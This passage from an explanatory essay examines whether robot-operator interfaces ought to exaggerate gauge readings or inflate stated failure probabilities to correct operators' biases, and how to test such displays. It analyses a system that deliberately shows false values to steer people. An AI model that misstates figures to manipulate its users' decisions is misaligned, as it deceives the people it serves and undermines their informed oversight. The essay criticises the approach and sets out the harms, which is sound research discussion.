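However, a gauge usually does more than inform one operator. A colleague who takes over the shift and reads gauges correctly would think the robot was tilting by 12.5 degrees. If the company's rules said to stop the robot at 12 degrees, an operator who followed the gauge would stop it at 9.6. After an accident, investigators would find 12.5 degrees in a recording of the screen and 10 in the robot's log. To understand the operator's decision, they would also need to know which correction the system was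 applying then, because it could differ between operators and change as the system learned. A company could log both values and give each person a separate view, but this would not help two people looking at the same screen.

An operator's actions are also weak evidence that their reading is biased. The operator who waits until 10 degrees before correcting may see the tilt accurately but tolerate more of it than the assumed policy allows. Asking about the task helps only if the answer includes such preferences. Asking operators what tilt they see would be a better test.

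Even if the bias is real, the system may estimate it wrongly. With the 12.5-degree correction, an operator who takes in only 60 per cent of the displayed tilt believes the tilt is 7.5 degrees, which is closer to the true 10 degrees than the 6 they would get from an accurate gauge. But an operator who takes in 95 per cent believes it is 11.9 degrees, which is further off than the 9.5 they would get from an accurate gauge. This correction helps operators who take in less than about 89 per cent of the tilt and harms those who take in more.

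The navigation task shows how much the operator model matters. When the system assumed that people's maps were complete, it kept naming objects they could not find on them, and people rated its guidance no more helpful than random messages. Learning the bias solved the problem, but Reddy and colleagues had to pool records from several people because one person's were too noisy. That bias was a single number, the same for everyone. Learning a more complicated bias that varied between operators would take much more data.

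The strongest contrary evidence is against the assumption of stability. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI system was right, using only its stated confidence, and learned the answer after each trial. Over 50 trials, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten to 87 per cent in the last ten when the system was overconfident, and from 62 to 88 per cent when it was underconfident. Both groups ended up doing as well as people whose system had neither fault. But when high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong, accuracy reached only 69 per cent, and 44 per cent of people failed to learn the pattern.

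If the kerb operator learns to read tilt correctly, the gauge that shows 12.5 degrees will mislead them by 2.5 degrees, which is worse than the original error of 2 degrees. The system could keep relearning the bias, but it would always rely on past actions, and it might correct an error that the operator was also correcting.

Reddy and colleagues assume that people's reading does not change once assistance begins, but say that when people do adapt in practice, this "tends to improve performance, rather than hurt it". This is plausible for an operator who learns only from the altered gauge. That operator already believes the angle is 10 degrees when it is 10, so experience gives them no reason to change, and if the correction were slightly wrong, they could learn to make up the difference. It is less convincing for someone who also uses an accurate gauge on another robot or takes a course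 in reading instruments. The evidence is also brief, since each person did ten assisted moon landings of at most ten seconds each.

### Telling the operator about the correction

Telling operators that a display has been altered is an obvious way to make the change more acceptable. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) proved that a person who knows an assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even if the assistant restricts what they observe. The paper contrasts this ideal person with one who "observes naively" and takes a thermometer reading of 37 degrees to mean that the temperature is 37 degrees.

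Correcting a gauge works only if the operator doesn't try to undo the correction. Suppose the company tells the operator that the gauge adds 25 per cent. The operator looks at 12.5 degrees, sees 10, and divides by 1.25 to allow for the exaggeration. This gives 8 degrees, the same misreading that the correction was meant to remove. To avoid this, the operator would also have to know about their own bias, but then they could correct an accurate gauge themselves. Telling the operator about the correction is safer when they respond to the gauge automatically, as people probably did in the moon-landing game.

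### Gauges and probabilities

Inflating a stated chance of failure is similar in principle to exaggerating the reading on a gauge marked in degrees, because both give a false value for something with a definite meaning. In practice, the inflated probability is harder to defend, mainly because the operator can't check it. The operator can see roughly how far the robot is tilting from the camera picture within seconds, but can't tell from a single crossing whether the chance of failure was 15 or 37.5 per cent. An operator who takes over because of the higher figure also never sees what the robot would have done.

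Inflating the stated chances also misleads anyone who takes them at face value. With accurate figures, the operator who treats stated chances as 40 per cent of their value takes over only at the worst kerb and loses an average of 8 points per crossing. With inflated figures (5, 12.5, 37.5 and 75 per cent), the average loss falls to 6.75 points, the lowest possible. But if the operator starts taking these figures at face value, they will also take over at the kerb where the robot fails 5 per cent of the time, and the average loss will return to 8 points. A colleague who reads numbers correctly and loses 20 points for a takeover would, if shown the inflated figures, take over needlessly at the kerb where the robot fails 15 per cent of the time.

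The direction of the bias is also less certain for probabilities, because people misread them differently depending on the format, as the earlier experiments on graphs showed. The formula that Nizri and colleagues used implies that people give too much weight to a 15 per cent risk, so their correction would display it as about 8.5 per cent. An operator who took that number literally would let the robot proceed. The invented operator above needed a correction in the other direction, and a company that guessed the direction wrongly would make the misreading worse.

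*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends keeping the model's calibrated probability available and making any altered signal explicit. At the kerb, the company could print "15 per cent" and add emphasis separately, for example with a labelled warning or the average loss from each action. An unmarked pointer could move further for the same tilt without showing a false number of degrees, provided all its users knew its scale.

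### Correcting the operator instead of the display

Some later systems also model what a person believes, but use true information to change it. *GOMA* (2024) describes a robot that plans its movements and speech together, based on how its words would change the person's beliefs. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a robot that can use explanations to resolve disagreements with its user about the state of the world. *Dynamic Information Sub-Selection for Decision Support* (2024) chooses which facts to show a biased decision-maker, for example leaving out one they would rely on too heavily. Its tests used simulated people.

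A robot can also teach operators to understand it better. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) treats a person's understanding of a robot as something that changes with experience. The system uses records of beginners to learn how this understanding changes, then chooses robot movements to improve it. In a study with a physical arm, the system helped people get better at remote control. The operator's bias doesn't have to be stable, but the system has to model how people learn as well as what they currently believe. This approach also suits a company that will employ the same operators for years. As Noti and colleagues showed with their example of the doctor, fitting information to a person's present understanding can lead to worse results in the long run than teaching them.

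Exaggeration may still help as a temporary training aid. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) taught people to recognise moth species, skin lesions and abnormal colon tissue. It altered the training images to strengthen the features that distinguished each category, then gradually reduced the alteration. It also started with easier images, so the exaggeration was only part of the method. On new, unaltered images, these learners beat chance by a margin 33 to 72 per cent larger than people who had trained on ordinary images did. A robot company could do the same with a tilt gauge in a simulator, showing 12.5 degrees for a true 10 at first and gradually reducing the excess to zero. It could then test whether operators read an accurate gauge correctly before they supervise a real robot.

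## Testing whether an interface improves decisions

Before a company replaces the display its kerb operators use, it needs evidence that they will make better decisions with the new one. Researchers usually report some of six measures, but only the last in the table shows how good the decisions were.

| Measure | How a researcher could obtain it at the kerb | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Ask what chance of failure the display shows | Whether the operator acts on it |
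| Trust | Ask for a rating of "I can depend on this robot" | Whether the robot deserves that trust at this kerb |
| Reliance | Count how often the operator lets the robot proceed | Whether those were the right crossings |
| Workload | Ask for a rating of mental effort | Whether the operator finds the task easy or has stopped checking |
| Situation awareness | Pause a simulation and ask what the robot is about to do | Whether the operator would choose the right action |
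| Decision score | Average the points lost per crossing | Why the operator lost them |

The first five can help to explain a decision score but cannot replace it.

Trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) asked people to choose between a healthcare robot's account and a person's memory when the two conflicted. Those who sided with the robot did not trust it significantly more than those who didn't. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's expressions restored some of the trust it had lost by making errors, though expressions don't prevent further errors.

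Reliance reflects the decision more directly, but a single overall figure is not enough. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes tasks where people decide whether to trust a whole system, such as a self-driving car, from tasks where they must decide case by case. The kerb task requires case-by-case decisions, so a researcher should count separately how often operators follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong.

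*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) gives enough detail to test whether an interface improves decisions. In the study, 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, before and after seeing an AI system's suggestion.

| AI's suggestion | Number of answers | Right before seeing it | Right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,674 | 71% | 80% |
| Wrong | 486 | 42% | 26% |
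| All | 2,160 | 65% | 68% |

Average accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, although wrong suggestions led people to miss more than a third of the answers they would otherwise have got right. The average still rose because the AI was right 77.5 per cent of the time. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) makes the same point about an earlier experiment, in which people became more willing to accept advice whether or not it was correct, and did better overall only because the AI was far more accurate than they were.

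### When trust rises and decisions get worse

Suppose a kerb operator can recognise the two riskier kinds of kerb in the camera picture and takes over at both, losing 6.75 points per crossing on average. The company adds a smooth animation and the line "most likely outcome: success". The operator's trust rating rises from 4 to 6 out of 7, and they start letting the robot proceed at the kerb where it fails 15 per cent of the time. Their average loss rises to 8 points.

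*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a similar result with real recruiters. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters who had a better AI system read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than those whose system was deliberately imperfect. People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's answers raised people's average confidence rating from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8 to 48.8 per cent.

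Questionnaires remain useful for finding out what annoys or confuses operators. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) recommends using them alongside measures of performance. It also warns against substitute tasks, such as asking people to guess what the AI will say, because results on these may not predict results on the real task.

### What participants need to know

A decision score is fair only if participants could have worked out the best choice. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, checked this for 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer that participants were unsure of, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying too much on the AI. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough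 information to identify the best choice, three of them in only some experimental conditions. Another 25 gave too little information, and four did not report enough detail to tell.

Participants therefore need to know the possible actions, outcomes and scores. They also need either the probability of each outcome, given what is on the screen, or enough background to calculate it.

Researchers can easily leave out that background. For example, the warning light from the earlier section on graphs comes on before 80 per cent of failures and 20 per cent of successes. If participants know that the robot fails at 13 per cent of crossings, they can work out that the chance of failure is 37 per cent when the light is on and 3.6 per cent when it is off. They should therefore take over only when it is on. If the researcher doesn't tell them the failure rate, a participant might reasonably assume that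 the robot fails half the time. The chance of failure with the light off would then be 20 per cent, and the participant would take over at every crossing. The researcher might report that people distrust the light, even though this participant interpreted it correctly and was wrong only about how often the robot fails.

The company must also pay participants by the same rule it uses to score their choices. Suppose it pays them each time they let the robot proceed when it would succeed or take over when it would fail. Success is more likely than failure at all four kinds of kerb, so participants earn most by never taking over. If the company then scores their choices with its usual penalties of 100 points for a failure and 10 for a takeover, the participants will look reckless. Only seven of the 39 studies used the same rule for payment and scoring.

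Judging choices by what happened afterwards causes a further problem, because a good choice can have a bad outcome. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella after seeing a forecast of rain and then stays dry. The choice was right if it gave the best average score for that forecast. At the kerb, hindsight reverses the ranking of two operators:

| Operator | Choices that match the outcome | Average points lost |
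|---|---|---|
| Takes over at the 15% and 30% kerbs | 59.5% | 6.75 |
| Never takes over | 87% | 13 |

The first operator makes the best possible decisions, but most of their takeovers look unnecessary afterwards. A researcher can avoid penalizing the operator for this by scoring each decision on its average loss, as in the bus experiment.

Studies that tell participants too little can still show whether a display helps. Hullman and colleagues accept that if researchers randomly assign people to see a display or not, and those who see it do better, the display caused the improvement. But the researchers can't conclude that people without it were biased. Giving participants full information doesn't guarantee that they understand it either, because some will skim or misread the instructions.

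### Information the operator already has

As explained earlier, a display can be worth less to operators who already learn something about the kerb from the camera picture. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure what a signal V adds to the information that people's own decisions D already contain:

R(D, V) − R(D),

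where R is the best average score possible with the information in brackets. They reason that any information people use must eventually show up in their decisions.

Suppose an operator with only the camera picture takes over at the 30 per cent kerb and nowhere else. Someone who saw only those decisions could do no better than copy them and lose 8 points on average. The company is considering two warning lamps, one that lights up only at the 30 per cent kerb and another that lights up only at the 15 per cent kerb.

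| Lamp lights up at | Points gained by someone with no other information | Points gained by adding it to this operator's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% kerb | 2 | 0 |
| The 15% kerb | 0 | 1.25 |

The first lamp is the better forecast for someone who can't see the kerb, but this operator already knows what it shows. The second lamp is useless alone, because the average risk is above 10 per cent whether it is on or off. It leads to the best possible decisions when combined with the operator's own judgement.

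However, the calculation can overstate what an operator is missing, because decisions alone don't show whether this operator overlooked the 15 per cent kerb or accepted its risk.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea on 421 people, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI system's prediction. The researchers gave two of the six facts about each house meaningless labels so people could make little use of them. One AI system used all six facts, and the other used only the four with meaningful labels. The researchers added noise to the first system's data to make the two almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent.

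People's errors fell by 6.24 percentage points with the system that had extra information and by 5.96 with the other. The difference was much larger (6.94 points against 5.31) when the display also highlighted the facts that had contributed information people lacked. With the other displays, the system with extra information reduced errors by only 5.88 and 5.96 points. These figures imply that it had no advantage without the highlighting, so the extra information apparently helped only when the display pointed people to it.

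In a separate analysis of judgements about whether videos were fake, Guo and colleagues estimated that the AI's predictions held about 65 per cent of the available value and people's unaided decisions about 15 per cent. The decisions people made after seeing the predictions held only about 30 per cent, which means that people did not use much of the AI's information.

People can also count the same evidence twice, as the simulated doctors did in Hilgard and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the robot fails at a certain kerb 4 per cent of the time when the ground is dry, and wet ground doubles the odds of failure, from 1:24 to 2:24. The forecasting program detects the wet ground through the camera and correctly displays 8 per cent. The operator also sees the wet ground, assumes the program has not accounted for it, and doubles the odds again. They believe the risk is about 14 per cent and take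 over unnecessarily.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out when this mistake makes advice harmful. It models a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although the two overlap. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The strength of each source of evidence is its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows in advance, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the AI's. The advice makes this person's estimates worse when

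τ_A < (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, the right-hand side is negative and the advice always helps. With more overlap, weak advice does harm. For example, let τ₀ and τ_H both be 1 and τ_A be 0.5. The person's average squared error without advice is then 0.5.

| Overlap | Error if the person allows for the overlap | Error if the person ignores it |
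|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.430 | 0.432 |
| 80% | 0.493 | 0.528 |

In the model, a person who allows for the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's always gains from its advice, if only slightly, and always does better than the AI alone. If the person ignores the overlap, a sufficiently strong AI does better alone than the person does with its advice. Because the person and the AI get their evidence from the same sources, they also tend to make mistakes on the same cases, which *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) calls shared blind spots.

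These results are mathematical and assume bell-shaped errors, but a company could test for double counting. It could show all operators the forecast of "8 per cent" and show only some of them the camera picture. If the forecast already uses everything relevant in the picture, and operators who see the picture take over more often, they are probably counting the wet ground twice. A label such as "forecast includes wet ground" might then help.

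*Explanations are a Means to an End* draws a distinction that gives the company three numbers to find, in order. The first is the most the display could be worth (3.25 points at the kerb). The second is how much of that value operators don't already get from their own judgement (1.25 points for the operator in the lamp example). The third is how much operators' scores actually improve when they have the display. If the second number is close to zero, there is little reason to run an experiment to find the third.

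### How people with AI compare with either alone

The broadest evidence on combining people with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. In tasks that involved choosing between options, this shortfall was 0.27.

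The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the corresponding figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

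Neither showing the AI's confidence nor adding an explanation made a significant difference across the experiments. This is discouraging for displays, though the result is an average over good and bad displays.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 trials. Only ten studies told participants whether they had been right. When people had explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. No study directly compared feedback with no feedback,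 so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

Newer AI systems have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. Gains over people alone were larger where explanations were provided, unlike in the earlier analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents may have affected some of these figures.

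For the kerb robot, this evidence means that an interface needs to do more than outperform unaided operators. If the software has the failure rate, it can apply the 10 per cent rule itself and call for a driver at the two riskier kerbs, which loses 6.75 points on average. An operator who decides whether to take over is worth having only if they have information the software lacks, such as that a child is standing behind the robot, or if the company needs a person to be responsible for the decision.

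### A test for the kerb robot

The company could randomly assign operators to four groups. All four groups would see the same camera picture on the same equipment, and only the added information would differ.

| Group | Added information | What a comparison with the row above shows |
|---|---|---|
| No display | None | |
| Point prediction | "Most likely outcome: success" | Whether a bare prediction helps or merely reassures |
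| Best hand-designed display | "15% chance of failure", with the average points lost for each action | Whether showing the risk and its consequences helps |
| Learned display | Signals from the trained interface mapping | Whether learning improves on good design |

The last comparison matters most for a learned interface, and many studies in earlier sections lacked it. The company should also calculate what the automatic 10 per cent rule would have scored on the same crossings, which requires no extra operators.

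The test should use operators and crossings that were not used to train the learned display. Otherwise, it could favor signals that suit only the people who trained the display. Before the main test, every operator should judge some crossings from the camera picture alone and estimate the chance of failure. The results show what operators already know, and the company can use them to adjust for differences in skill between the groups.

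Such differences largely determine how many operators the test needs. If operators' average losses had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the company would need about 36 operators in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two displays. More crossings per operator would not make up for having only five operators, because those five might be unusually cautious.

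The test also needs many crossings, because two equally good displays could easily differ by several failures. At the kerb where the robot fails 2 per cent of the time, 100 attempts produce two failures on average, but the chance of none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent, and the chance of five or more is about 5 per cent. The company would need about 2,300 crossings with each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one had halved the failure rate from 2 to 1 per cent.

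Scoring each decision by its average loss removes most of this noise, but only if the forecasts are right. A test should also include recorded crossings in which the forecast was badly wrong, such as those on ice that the simulator had left out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions. A test without such cases would miss the harm a persuasive display can do. If the company includes more failures than operators would meet at work, it should tell them so and weight the results by how often each kind of crossing occurs in practice. Even then, operators who expect frequent failures may be more alert than usual.

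Feedback in the test should also match feedback on the job. If operators at work see what the robot does only when they let it proceed, telling them the outcome of every crossing in the test would let them learn faster than they could on the job.

The company should bring the same operators back after they have used their display at work for several weeks, and test them on new crossings. By then, operators may have learned to correct for a misleading signal or stopped looking at a useful one. A learned display that keeps adapting may also have changed, so the company should save the version each operator saw. A few crossings with a takeover penalty of 20 points instead of 10 would show whether operators had learned about the risk or only when to press the button. Robot studies rarely bring operators back after weeks of use. The 25 people in the study by Belsare and colleagues, for example,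 each took part for about 75 minutes.

### Whether novices can stand in for professionals

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* gives some reason for caution about testing the interface on students or people recruited online, even though recruiting 36 professional robot operators for each group would be difficult. In the study, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each by giving it a new point to head for. Eleven were novices, 11 knew something about robotics but were new to the simulator, and five were experienced. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

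The robot explored significantly more after interventions by the intermediate and experienced groups than it did alone. After novices' interventions, it did no better than alone, and sometimes worse. Novices were still about as confident as the experienced operators, averaging 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10 respectively, while the intermediate group averaged 4.2. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

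These differences are less certain than the reported significance suggests. The analysis treats 108 interventions as independent, although they came from 27 people, only five of whom were experienced. The researchers also grouped people by self-reported experience.

If novices at the kerb also step in too early, testing a display on them could exaggerate its benefit. Suppose novices without a display take over at every kerb except the safest and lose an average of 8 points per crossing, while professionals already recognise the two riskier kerbs and lose 6.75. Displaying the exact failure rates could then save novices 1.25 points per crossing without improving the professionals' scores.

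Professionals may also follow advice less readily than the public. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested dermatologists with an AI adviser. They switched to the AI's answer only 10 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 86 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Members of the public who classified paintings in an earlier experiment were more easily swayed in both situations, though the difference in task may explain part of this. People with experience of AI also seem harder to mislead. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled them in 32.3 per cent of cases, compared with 40.2 per cent for people without experience.

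Novices can still help the company discard displays that people misread, since the professional grid operators in the wildfire experiments responded to the same visual cues as everyone else. Results from the intermediate group in the tunnel study suggest that people with some robotics training may be better substitutes than complete beginners. But to estimate how many points a display will save, the company needs its own operators. If it has only a dozen, each could use the hand-designed and learned displays in alternate weeks, with half starting on each. Operators might carry habits over from one display to the other, but comparing each operator with themselves would make differences in skill between operators matter much less.
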